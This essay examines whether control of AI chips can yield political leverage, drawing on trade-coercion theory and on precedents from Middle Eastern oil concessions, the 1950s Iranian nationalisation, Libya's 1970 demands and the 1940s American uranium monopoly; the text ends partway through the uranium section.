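# Oil, uranium and rare earths as precedents for control of AI chips

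## What turns control of a resource into political leverage

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the best ones to China. Officials and analysts often compare compute with oil or enriched uranium. The comparison implies that whoever controls compute will hold lasting political power over everyone who needs it. We can check this claim against earlier attempts to draw power from a resource, including the foreign oil companies' contracts in the Middle East, the American monopoly on uranium and the atomic bomb in the 1940s, the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and China's restrictions on rare earths (metals important for strong magnets) in 2010 and again in 2025 and 2026.

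The US government made the comparison part of its diplomacy in December 2025, when the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in a launch statement that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, while the twenty-first "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (Evertiq, *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026). In February 2026 he told Congress that the defining question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", and who would have to depend on those in control (New India Abroad, *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*).

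The Pax Silica Declaration itself is milder. The full text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not mention oil. The signatories list "compute and semiconductors" among the areas for joint projects, promise trusted partners access to the technology, and write that economic security requires "reducing coercive dependencies". So the governments want to avoid depending on others at least as much as they want others to depend on them. Seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The declaration is not binding, as Semafor's *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* noted, so a member could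 keep selling to an outsider without breaking any obligation under it.

### Leverage, coercion, denial, monopoly and chokepoints

Leverage is the ability to change what another government does by controlling something it needs. A parent who holds the car keys has leverage over a teenager who wants to drive, even if neither of them mentions the keys. This follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

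*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) criticizes economists for usually defining economic power too narrowly, as monopoly: the position of a sole seller who can charge well above cost. The only drinks stall in a stadium can charge double for water, but the higher price doesn't change which team the spectators support. A monopolist may be able to gain leverage by asking for something other than money, but many have never tried, so high profits from a resource are weak evidence of political power.

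Coercion means threatening or imposing a cut-off to obtain a stated concession. For example, a landlord coerces tenants by locking the laundry room until they clear their bicycles from the stairs. Clayton and colleagues give the Suez crisis of 1956 as an example between governments. While speculators were attacking the pound, the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal.

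Denial means withholding a good to keep a rival weaker, with no concession that would end the cut-off. A restaurant owner who won't share a recipe with a competitor, whatever the competitor offers, is practising denial. Coercion has succeeded once the target gives way, and supply can then resume, but denial works only while the rival stays behind. The supplier therefore has to keep withholding the good, and the rival has no reason to hold back from making it.

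A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and buyers cannot quickly replace. Shops on an island with a single bridge may buy from fifty wholesalers and still depend on whoever can close the bridge. Counting the sellers of a finished product can miss this dependence.

### Hirschman's theory of dependence

The modern theory of trade as a source of power begins with Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, written in 1941 and 1942 and published in 1945. Hirschman was an economist who had escaped from Nazi-occupied Europe, and his immediate concern was the economic pressure Germany had put on its neighbours before the war.

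If trade benefits both countries, each can threaten to harm the other by interrupting it. The threat is stronger the more the threatened country gains from the trade and the harder it would be for that country to buy or sell elsewhere. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. Stopping this trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only inconvenience its neighbour, even though the trade has the same value for both.

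Adam Smith had seen the danger too, but he expected free trade to remove it by spreading commerce across "a great number of small channels", so that nobody need fear the closure of any one. Hirschman doubted that free trade would do this by itself. A small country's basic defence was to avoid doing too large a share of its trade with any one great power. Hirschman devised an index to measure this concentration, and economists now call a version of it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

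A supplier's power over a buyer comes from the gap between what the buyer has with the trade and what it has without it. Suppose a buyer earns 100 with access to the supplier's goods and 70 after losing them and adjusting as best it can. The supplier can demand concessions that leave the buyer worse off by up to 30, and beyond that the buyer does better to refuse. The supplier can widen the gap by making the trade more attractive, for instance with low prices, or by making the alternatives worse. The buyer's concern is the 70, because that is what it has left if the supplier cuts it off.

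A resource's importance alone is a poor guide to political leverage. A good can be vital to a modern economy and still give its seller no leverage if a dozen other sellers can deliver it next month.

### How the controlled share and substitutes set the size of the gap

Hirschman's index measures concentration but not how easily buyers can switch suppliers. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for switching. Its two inputs are the controlled share, w, and the elasticity of substitution, s. The controlled share is the part of a buyer's supply that one country, or a coalition acting together, can withhold, measured as a fraction of the buyer's spending on imports of the good. The elasticity measures how easily buyers can replace one source with another, and a low value means that replacement is hard. At an elasticity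 of 6, a 1 per cent rise in one seller's price relative to another's reduces the quantity bought from that seller, relative to the other, by about 6 per cent.

Imagine the buyer's imports of some good as a basket with varieties from several countries. The price index of the basket is the cost of the cheapest mix that does a given amount of work. If the supplier withholds the share w, the index rises by the factor

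(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1)), for s greater than 1.

In this type of model, the price index raised to the power 1 − s is a sum with one term for each seller, and each seller's share of the sum equals its share of the buyer's spending. Removing sellers with a combined share w leaves 1 − w of the sum. Raising 1 − w to the power 1/(1 − s) gives the factor above.

With an elasticity of 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods, a supplier that withholds 85 per cent of the basket raises the basket's price index by a factor of about 1.46. Withholding 95 per cent raises it by a factor of 1.82. With an elasticity of 2, the factors are about 6.7 and 20. The table's last column uses an elasticity of 1.78, their figure for financial services, which customers find hard to replace.

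| Share withheld | s = 6 | s = 2 | s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 10.0 | 19.1 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 20.0 | 46.6 |

In every column, the factor rises slowly at first and then steeply. An increase of only 10 points in the supplier's share, from 85 to 95 per cent, cuts the buyer's other sources by two-thirds, from 15 per cent to 5. The buyer benefits in the same way when the supplier's share falls. Clayton and colleagues judge that a coalition loses an enormous amount of power when its share of a country's financial services falls from 90 to 80 per cent, and that the newcomer who takes the other 10 per cent does not gain that power. One modest alternative may be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand most of the pressure.

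Leverage also depends on which countries act together. Clayton and colleagues calculate American power both for the United States alone and for a coalition with its allies. The coalition's power is much greater because its members together supply nearly all the finance that many countries import. Chips raise the same issue because the know-how, the machines and the ports may all lie in different countries, as Helberg told the *Financial Times*, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (November 2026). When several governments together control a share of the supply, that control lasts only while they agree.

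### What the price formula leaves out

The formula describes the medium run. Clayton and colleagues assume that a buyer who loses a supplier has had time to rearrange its purchases fully, but not to build a new industry. In the first weeks of a shortage, the harm can be far greater than the formula predicts. A car factory that lacks one part stops until engineers have tested a replacement and another supplier has agreed to deliver it, however easy substitution is in the long run. After some years, the formula will instead tend to overstate the harm, since new mines or factories may have opened.

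They also treat the buyer as so small that the remaining sellers will fill all its orders at the old price. This assumption fits a single country under sanctions but fits a general shortage poorly, because many buyers then compete for the same leftover supply, and sellers whose plants already run at capacity cannot supply more.

The price factor also omits home production and the buyer's total spending on the good, although the fuller version of the model includes both. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good makes up 1 per cent of a country's spending on inputs and a supplier withholds 95 per cent of the imports. With the settings that Clayton and colleagues use for goods, producers lose about 2.4 per cent of their profits if the country imports all of the good, 0.9 per cent if it imports half, and 0.1 per cent if it imports a tenth. The loss depends mostly on how easily the good can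 be replaced. With their settings for finance, which make replacement harder, the country that imports half loses about 8 per cent.

That is a problem because, as the three economists concede, elasticities are "notoriously difficult" to estimate. The economists' broad categories can also hide narrow inputs. They estimate that almost all of China's power in 2019 came from manufacturing and other goods, but they group those goods together, and they mention rare earths as an input where China's share may be much higher than the average. Losing a cheap input that has no substitute can stop production worth thousands of times its price, and a model based on spending on broad sectors will tend to miss this.

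Clayton and colleagues compute losses from trade shares and elasticities, not from episodes of coercion. The result is a ceiling on what a supplier could extract. Whether a government gives in to a demand below that ceiling depends on factors outside the model, such as whether it believes the threat and how it values the concession. A government may accept a large economic loss rather than give up territory or a weapons programme. In their 2025 paper, Clayton and colleagues call for credible evidence on what economic threats achieve.

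### Why leverage tends to wear away

Buyers can anticipate a threat. In the simplest version of the model, a supplier with full freedom to coerce takes the buyer's whole gain from the trade. In the earlier example, the buyer would earn 100 and hand over 30, leaving it with the 70 it would have had without the trade. Its government can help only by raising that 70, which it can do by subsidising a home alternative and steering firms away from the foreign good.

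Clayton and colleagues add that many alternatives improve with use. A payment system works better when more banks join it, and a factory's costs fall as its output grows. Every purchase from the dominant supplier therefore weakens the home alternative a little. In the simple model, each government does best by banning the foreign service, which leaves the supplier with no power because nobody depends on it. Clayton and colleagues regard this as an extreme case, but in their general model governments still tend to move in that direction. Each government ignores the harm its withdrawal does to others, so all of them can end up poorer than if nobody had made threats.

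The other result, which follows from this, is that a dominant supplier can keep more power by binding itself not to use all of it. If the supplier could commit to taking no more than 10 of the buyer's 100, the buyer would keep 90, which is better than 70. The buyer's government would then have a reason to let firms go on buying, and the supplier would collect 10 every year when it might otherwise have collected nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly in this way, as rules that also serve the strong countries that sponsor them.

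Such a promise is hard to make believable. According to the paper, the United States under Trump and China under Xi have both used economic threats on a much larger scale than earlier administrations, and other countries have responded with policies to reduce their exposure. The theory does not specify how long that response takes. A country may need months to find another seller of a common metal and decades to reproduce a complicated machine. In the second case, the supplier may have got what it wanted long before the substitute arrives.

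### Stocks and flows

The formula also omits the buyer's existing stock, meaning the equipment or material it already holds. Oil is mostly a flow, which must keep arriving because engines and power stations burn it, while chips accumulate as a stock and keep working after deliveries stop.

Suppose a country burns 1 million barrels of oil a day, has 60 million in storage and loses 70 per cent of its supply. If it keeps burning oil at the same rate, its tanks will be empty in about 86 days, and ministers know the date. Now suppose another country owns 1 million AI chips of evenly spread ages, each with a working life of five years. After a year with no new chips, it still has 800,000, and its existing services can run much as before, with somewhat less capacity.

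A country cut off from new chips still falls behind. If it and a rival each began with 1 million chips and the rival doubled its stock over the year, the country's share of their combined total would drop from a half to less than a third. That can matter greatly in a competition, but it doesn't force a government to give in by any particular date. Cutting off a stock good is therefore better suited to denial than to quick coercion.

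The line between stocks and flows is not perfectly sharp. Governments store oil, and chips wear out and need constant electricity. A company that rents computing time from a foreign data centre receives a flow that the owner can cut off within hours.

### Four questions for every case

Political leverage depends partly on how much of the supply one country, or a coalition acting together, could withhold. The relevant figure is the share of what the particular buyer needs, at the stage of the supply chain where that buyer has the fewest alternatives. World market share can overstate or understate this figure, and a coalition's combined share overstates it if some members keep selling.

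Political leverage depends partly on how soon a cut-off harms the buyer. Stockpiles and existing equipment delay the harm, and a supplier that also loses money from the cut-off may end it before the buyer runs out of supplies.

Control of a resource gives the most leverage between the time the buyer begins to suffer damage and the time substitutes arrive. Substitutes include other sellers, new domestic production, smuggling, and ways of doing without the good.

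Judging whether a supplier had leverage requires comparing what it demanded with what it obtained. There must be some change in what the other government did, and a plausible case that it would have acted differently with supplies intact. A shortage or a jump in prices proves only that the supplier can do damage. Where the supplier demanded nothing, the case is one of denial, and the test is whether the rival stayed weaker, by how much and for how many years.

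## Oil concessions in the Middle East, 1901 to 1980: how foreign companies gained and lost control

For most of the twentieth century, foreign companies produced the Middle East's oil under concessions, which were long-term contracts giving a company the exclusive right to find, produce and sell the oil in all or part of a country. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*, the company bore the financial risk and could use or sell the oil as it chose, while the government received specified payments as owner of the resource. In the early 1950s the companies defeated an Iranian attempt to end this arrangement, but by 1980 they had lost nearly all their concessions in the region.

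### The D'Arcy concession of 1901

Persia, which became Iran in 1935, granted the concession that started the Middle Eastern oil industry. The shah needed cash, and on 28 May 1901 he sold the oil rights to William Knox D'Arcy, an English investor who had made a fortune from Australian gold. The 60-year concession covered about 480,000 square miles, nearly twice the area of Texas. It left out five northern provinces because Russia regarded the north as its sphere of influence.

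D'Arcy promised £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of annual net profits, according to the copy in the British Library's *Assurances, Undertakings and Agreements, Etc., Made by Certain Chiefs and Khans* (1926). In return he received the right to drill, free use of uncultivated state land, and exemption from all taxes on his land, exports and imported machinery, according to the full English text reproduced in Norouzi's *The D'Arcy Concession* (2025). The concession also gave him the sole right to lay pipelines to the Persian Gulf, and the government promised never to let anyone else build one to the southern coast. A Russian company that found oil in the north would therefore have had no pipeline route to the Gulf.

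Persia could appoint a commissioner, whom the company had to consult. D'Arcy paid the commissioner's salary of £1,000 a year. Ordinary workmen had to be Persian, but managers, engineers, drillers and foremen did not. When the 60-year concession ended, the state would get the buildings and equipment for free. The directors, whom D'Arcy chose, decided how much oil the company produced and what it charged, and none of the concession's eighteen articles gave the government a say in either.

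D'Arcy took a large risk in return for these terms, which look one-sided now. By 1904 the venture was close to collapse, and Burmah Oil, a British company, rescued it in 1905. The drillers struck oil in May 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed Anglo-Iranian and then British Petroleum (BP), took over the concession. In 1914 the British government bought 51 per cent of the company to secure fuel for the navy, and appointed two directors who could veto decisions on political matters.

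Persia's share of "net profits" caused disputes for decades because the company calculated the profits itself. It left out its foreign subsidiaries' earnings and deducted the discount it gave the Royal Navy. In 1931, during the Depression, the company's profits fell by about 36 per cent, but its payment to Persia fell by 76 per cent. Reza Shah had the negotiating file thrown into a stove and cancelled the concession in November 1932.

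The new contract of 1933 cut the concession area to 100,000 square miles and replaced the profit share with a fixed royalty per ton, a share of what the company distributed to shareholders, and a guaranteed minimum payment. Iran's income averaged 21.5 US cents a barrel between 1933 and 1951, up from 12.3 cents under the old terms. But the contract also extended the concession by 32 years, to the end of 1993, and the company still decided how much oil to produce.

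### The Red Line Agreement and shared ownership

To keep prices up, the oil companies in the Middle East had to agree on who would produce less. The region had far more oil than it could sell, and a company with one large concession could not hold up the price if its neighbours sold more cheaply. An American government mission concluded in early 1944 that any one of the groups operating in Saudi Arabia, Iran, Kuwait or Iraq could by itself meet the world's demand for Middle Eastern oil for many years. The US Senate's Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations quoted this estimate in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (1975), part of its report on the oil companies.

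They did this partly by owning oil jointly. In July 1928 the owners of what became the Iraq Petroleum Company signed the Red Line Agreement. Anglo-Persian, Royal Dutch-Shell, the French company CFP and a group of American firms each held 23.75 per cent of the company, and the Armenian businessman Calouste Gulbenkian held the other 5 per cent. They agreed not to compete with one another anywhere in the former Ottoman Empire. According to American Heritage, Gulbenkian marked the empire's boundary on a map in red pencil, and the line took in Iraq and the whole Arabian Peninsula except Kuwait. Iran was outside the line.

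Fitzgerald (1991), in *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime*, calls this regime "tough" because its members had signed a binding contract and could sue each other for breaking it. In a separate agreement of the same year, the largest companies divided up markets and set prices. That agreement came to cover 85 per cent of crude oil output outside the United States.

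The Red Line Agreement bound only the companies that had signed it. Standard Oil of California (Socal), which had not signed, found oil in Bahrain in 1932 and won a concession in Saudi Arabia in 1933. Three Red Line members tried to buy it out between 1934 and 1936. The French at first insisted on their contractual share of anything the others bought, and the talks dragged on until Socal partnered with Texaco instead, which had a sales network in Asia but too little oil outside the United States.

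By 1947 the newcomers' Saudi oil cost 33 cents a barrel to produce, and they could sell it for 90 cents while the older companies charged $1.30 or more. Exxon and Mobil, as they were later called, arranged to buy 30 and 10 per cent of Aramco, the company that held the Saudi concession. One Mobil executive wrote that making Aramco charge its owners a higher price would stabilise the world price by "preventing oil from being offered on the market". Exxon and Mobil were bound by the Red Line Agreement, so they had to get out of it first, and the State Department supported them over French protests.

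Seven companies now dominated oil outside the United States: Exxon, Mobil, Socal, Texaco, Gulf, BP and Shell. Staff of the FTC, the American competition agency, reported in 1952 that the seven controlled most of the oil and most of the foreign refining, transport and marketing. The Senate subcommittee pointed out that Exxon and Mobil, which had shares in oil production in both Iraq and Saudi Arabia, could shift production from one country to the other. A government that quarrelled with such a company risked losing sales to its neighbour.

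### Iran nationalises its oil, 1951 to 1954

After the Second World War, the British treasury was earning more from Iranian oil than Iran was. In 1947 Anglo-Iranian paid £16.8 million in British tax and £7.1 million to Iran. Two years later the company offered terms that would have raised its payment for 1949 from £13.5 million to £22.9 million. By then Venezuela was receiving half of the profits on its oil, and Iranian politicians wanted the same. Parliament never approved the offer, and in March 1951 it voted to nationalise the industry. In April Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the nationalisation campaign, became prime minister.

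Mossadegh's oil advisers had persuaded him that the world could not replace Iranian oil and that the West would soon have to accept his terms. Iran had been the largest exporter in the Middle East, but its production fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, almost none of which was exported. Over the same period, world production rose from 10.9 million barrels a day to 13.0 million, and the increase was more than three times Iran's 1950 production.

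Producers in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq and the United States supplied the extra oil. The US government exempted nineteen American companies from antitrust law so that they could pool supplies and facilities, and a British committee worked with them to move oil to wherever it was short. Exxon had agreed in 1947 to buy large amounts of oil from Anglo-Iranian for twenty years, starting in 1952. Under the contract, Anglo-Iranian could choose whether the oil came from Iran or Kuwait, so it could still supply Exxon after losing Iran.

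Iran still had its oil, but it needed buyers, and ships to carry it. The other large companies had their own concessions to protect, and buying from Iran would have encouraged other governments to nationalise. Anglo-Iranian also published notices in newspapers around the world, threatening to sue anyone who bought the oil. A British court in Aden ruled that a cargo on the tanker *Rose Mary* still belonged to the company. In October 1952 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told his colleagues that only the major companies had enough tankers to move Iranian oil in large volumes.

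Howard Page of Exxon later told the Senate subcommittee that his company had not boycotted Iran, because it had not been buying Iranian oil before. The subcommittee accepted this as substantially correct. A boycott is hard for the target to break when each company merely declines to start buying, because no company has to give anything up.

Britain's offers improved as the boycott went on, because the United States feared that Iran would turn communist and pressed for a settlement. The last offer, in February 1953, would have left Iranians managing their own industry. An international court would have decided the compensation, and Anglo-Iranian would have held only a share in a group that marketed the oil. Mossadegh refused it, which J. H. Bamberg, BP's historian, considers a great mistake. Mossadegh wrote in his memoirs that if a court had ordered even minimal compensation, people would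 have called anyone who had accepted its authority a traitor.

In August 1953 the army overthrew Mossadegh, with secret help from the US Central Intelligence Agency. The boycott had left his government without oil income and was one reason he lost his allies, but we cannot tell whether he would have fallen without the coup, or whether the coup would have succeeded in a prosperous country. Economic pressure alone had not produced a settlement in more than two years.

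The new government signed an agreement with a consortium of foreign companies in September 1954. Anglo-Iranian, which took the name British Petroleum that December, received 40 per cent of the consortium. Five American companies received 8 per cent each, Shell 14 per cent and CFP 6 per cent. In 1955 the Americans each gave up one percentage point to a group of smaller firms, which Page agreed were "window dressing". Iran's national oil company owned the fields and the refinery, but the consortium ran them and split the profits equally with the government. The agreement was to last 25 years and could be extended to 40. Iran owed BP £25 million in compensation, and the other members paid BP far more for their shares.

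The companies then had to make room for Iranian oil. Page testified that the Aramco partners warned the Saudi king, Ibn Saud, that they could not increase Saudi output much for a while. The king agreed, as long as they took no more oil from Iran than they were obliged to. The Iranian government regained an income from oil, and the companies still decided how fast production grew in each country.

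### How control passed to the governments

Equal profit sharing spread through the Middle East around 1950, when Aramco accepted it in Saudi Arabia. It raised governments' incomes and gave them a direct interest in the "posted price", the official price the companies used to calculate profits for tax. For example, if the posted price were $1.80 a barrel and production cost 20 cents, the profit would be $1.60 and the government would receive 80 cents. If the company then cut the posted price by 18 cents, the government would lose 9 cents a barrel, and under the concessions it had no right to object.

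In February 1959 the companies made a cut of exactly that size, according to the British journalist Anthony Sampson. They made another in August 1960. The next month Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in Baghdad to defend the price. OPEC achieved little at first. Its members had different interests and found it hard to agree to sell less oil, because several wanted to sell more. Between 1955 and 1972 Iran's income per barrel rose only from 80 cents to $1.36, while its production rose fifteenfold.

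Meanwhile new companies were offering governments better terms. In 1957 the Italian state company ENI, which the large companies had shut out of the Iranian consortium, agreed to a partnership that gave Iran 75 per cent of the profits. According to Clark, later newcomers such as Occidental Petroleum offered far more than the established concessions did, and OPEC members used these offers to put pressure on the older companies. The newcomers also cut prices to win customers, which weakened the seven's hold on the market.

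Libya's government was the first to exploit this fully. Occidental produced about 100 barrels a day in total in 1959, and its Libyan fields eventually raised that to 800,000, according to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Exxon could survive a stoppage in one country because it had oil in many others, but Sampson notes that it knew Occidental was far more vulnerable.

Muammar Gaddafi, who had seized power in Libya in 1969, summoned the 21 foreign producers in January 1970 and told them that Libyans had lived for 5,000 years without oil and could do so again. The government then restricted production and threatened to stop the exports of companies that refused to pay more. Occidental agreed in September, and the others followed. The posted price rose by 30 cents a barrel, and the government's share of the profits increased to more than half.

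In *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970), the American ambassador, Joseph Palmer, explained why the threat had worked. Demand for oil had outrun all forecasts. The Libyan restrictions and the closure of a pipeline from Saudi Arabia had cut Mediterranean supply by about a million barrels a day, and replacement oil from the Persian Gulf had to travel much farther when tankers were already scarce. Libya also had many oil companies with different interests, and it had enough savings to afford losing income for a while. Palmer observed that many oil officials in the producing countries had not witnessed Mossadegh's defeat, and he expected them to learn from Libya instead.

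Iran quickly learned to ask for more than Libya had obtained, and Libya then asked for more than Iran. In the University of North Texas' *Oral History Interview with William Tucker* (1985), Tucker remembers this as a poker game in which the two countries leapfrogged each other.

Governments then moved from demanding higher payments to taking ownership. Iraq nationalised its main fields in 1972. In early 1973 Iran told the consortium that it would not renew the 1954 agreement when the first 25 years ended, and that the member companies would then be ordinary customers. The companies chose to give up control at once in return for 20 years as privileged buyers, with a discount of 22 cents a barrel. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages from 1973, the year of the Arab oil embargo, to 1980. By then foreign ownership of oil production had also ended in Iraq and Kuwait, according to MEED's *A new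 world energy order*, although foreign companies kept 40 per cent of the main producer in Oman.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon offered a general explanation of why such contracts don't last, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, nobody knows whether the project will succeed. The company can take its money elsewhere, and the government has neither the capital nor the skills to do the work itself. The first contract therefore favours the company.

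Once an oil company has built wells, pipelines and a refinery, it can't take them away. Suppose a field costs $100 million to develop and then earns $20 million a year after running costs. Before drilling, the company might refuse any contract that left it less than $12 million a year. After drilling, it would rather accept $3 million a year than leave with nothing, so the government can demand a much larger share without stopping production.

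Success also removes the risk that justified the original terms. After thirty years of oil production, a contract that seemed fair when the company might have lost everything looks scandalous, and politicians can win support by attacking it. Meanwhile, local officials and engineers learn how the industry works, so the government needs the company less. Vernon concluded that bargaining power moves to the host country, which then demands new terms or takes over.

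Most of these conditions were present in Iran in 1951. Anglo-Iranian had sunk its money into the fields and into one of the world's great refineries at Abadan, and decades of production had removed any doubt about the oil. Iranians had less experience in the senior technical jobs, which the 1901 contract had left open to foreigners. But even if they had run everything perfectly, they would have lacked tankers and customers, because the company and its allies still controlled access to the market. The argument therefore also requires that the company no longer supply anything the host cannot replace, a condition that Iran did not meet in 1951.

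Libya fits Vernon's theory better than Iran does, although its success did not depend on learning the oil business. As the theory requires, Occidental could not move its wells. Libya demanded more money from companies that would go on running the wells and selling the oil, whereas Mossadegh had demanded the whole industry and then had to operate it against the companies' opposition. Libya also acted when tankers were scarce, while Iran had acted when other countries could easily produce more. If Libya had made its threat in 1951, the companies could probably have replaced its oil.

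The Iranian takeover of 1973 is closer to what Vernon described. By then the national oil company had spent sixteen years in joint ventures with foreign firms. The new agreement let it export 200,000 barrels a day itself, rising to 1.5 million by 1981, a target it passed in 1977. But the oil market was also tight in 1973, so we can't tell from this case how much the learning contributed. The theory also doesn't predict when power will shift, and foreign companies held on in Iran for 72 years after D'Arcy signed his contract.

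### The four questions

Iran produced about 6 per cent of the world's oil in 1950, too little for its loss to hurt buyers while other fields could raise output. The companies controlled nearly all the tankers and foreign sales outlets that Iran needed to sell its oil in bulk. Libya did not dominate world production either, but in 1970 it could withhold oil that Europe could not quickly replace.

The boycott hurt Iran within months by cutting off its main source of foreign income, but Mossadegh stayed in office for more than two years after nationalisation. The feared oil shortage in Europe never came. In Libya, the companies gave in only about eight months after Gaddafi first met them. Occidental stood to lose most of its oil, while the Libyan government could live on its savings.

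Buyers had replaced Iran's oil by 1952. Iran found no substitute for the large companies' tankers and customers before the coup, and building its own export business took until the 1970s. Oil from the Persian Gulf could have replaced Libya's, but there were too few tankers to carry it, and shipyards could not deliver enough new ones in time to help Occidental.

Anglo-Iranian wanted its concession back, but it got 40 per cent of a consortium and substantial compensation, and only after a coup. Libya demanded a higher price for its oil and got it. The region's governments later took over the industry itself. Iran's oil income was about $1 a barrel from 1955 to 1973 and about $10 from 1974 to 1978, mostly because prices rose. American officials had described the oil companies in 1953 as "instruments of our foreign policy", but the disputes in Iran and Libya were over who owned the oil and how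 much it earned. Neither cut-off was an attempt to make a government change its policy on anything else.

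## The American uranium and atomic bomb monopoly, 1943 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. During the war it and Britain had begun to buy up the uranium that any other country would need to make them. The American government set no terms on which it would sell uranium to the Soviet Union, so its policy on ore was denial, unlike that of Anglo-Iranian, which kept customers away from Iran's oil to get its concession back. The bomb was also a possible means of coercion, and some American officials hoped it would make Soviet leaders easier to bargain with.

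### Why ore looked like the point of control

More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most of the rest is uranium-235, which can. One way to get material for a bomb is to enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, to a very high level. The other is to put natural uranium in a reactor, where a little of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then separate out the plutonium chemically. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Both methods start with many tons of uranium.

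General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. He could not control knowledge of the physics, because scientists in several countries had been working on the same problem before the war. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material.

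Uranium ore looked easier to control. Geologists believed that uranium was rare and that most of it lay in a few rich deposits, according to Adamson in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* (2017). They knew of three important mines: Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, Port Radium in Canada, and Joachimsthal (now Jáchymov) in Czechoslovakia. But hardly anyone had looked for others. According to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, uranium was used mainly in a yellow pigment before the war.

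By the end of 1943 Groves controlled the uranium supply from the Congo and Canada, while Germany held the Czechoslovak mine. He also started a secret survey of the world's uranium, in which his staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. The project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

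### The Combined Development Trust

In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can also turn into bomb material. Its most important supplier was the Belgian Congo. Paul-Henri Spaak stated the terms that September in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944). The mining company Union Minière would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or 1,560 tonnes. During that contract and for ten years afterwards, the two governments would have first refusal on all uranium and thorium from the Congo.

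Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but it could not use any for energy unless the United States and Britain agreed. In return, the two governments promised to help the company get materials to reopen the mine. They also promised Belgium a share, on "equitable terms", in any commercial use of the Congo's ore for energy.

The Trust then turned to other countries. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that by December 1945 the Trust was trying to secure all the uranium in Portugal, and the United States had an agreement with Brazil on sands that contained thorium. Similar sands in the Indian state of Travancore were no longer being mined, and the British had full control of exports. Groves told the committee, which supervised the Trust, that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposit within ten years, which would have left none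 for later buyers.

American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy. According to Holloway, Soviet intelligence knew about this and knew that American bombers had hit a German uranium plant on Groves's orders.

### Groves's letter of 3 December 1945

In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), Groves told Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries already producing it. They also controlled 60 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that could soon support commercial mining. That 60 per cent was all in South Africa, and Sweden had the other 40 per cent.

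Groves then considered large low-grade deposits that somebody might develop in ten years or more "if no consideration is given to costs". The Trust's countries controlled only 35 per cent of these deposits, in the United States and India. Russia and Argentina had the other 65 per cent. Groves wrote that Russia's resources were far inferior and would probably remain out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He called all his figures rough approximations and saw no possibility of controlling all the world's uranium.

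In discussing the letter, the committee heard that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would require radically new extraction methods. Groves added that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The committee reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of every deposit worldwide.

The monopoly therefore covered only cheap ore. A mining company would have left the Soviet deposits alone, but Stalin's government was willing to pay almost anything for uranium. Steury, in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), defines high-grade ore as at least 50 per cent uranium, so two tons yield at least a ton of the metal. In 1947 the Soviet mines in Central Asia processed 176,600 tons of ore to obtain 66 tons of uranium, or nearly 2,700 tons of ore per ton of uranium.

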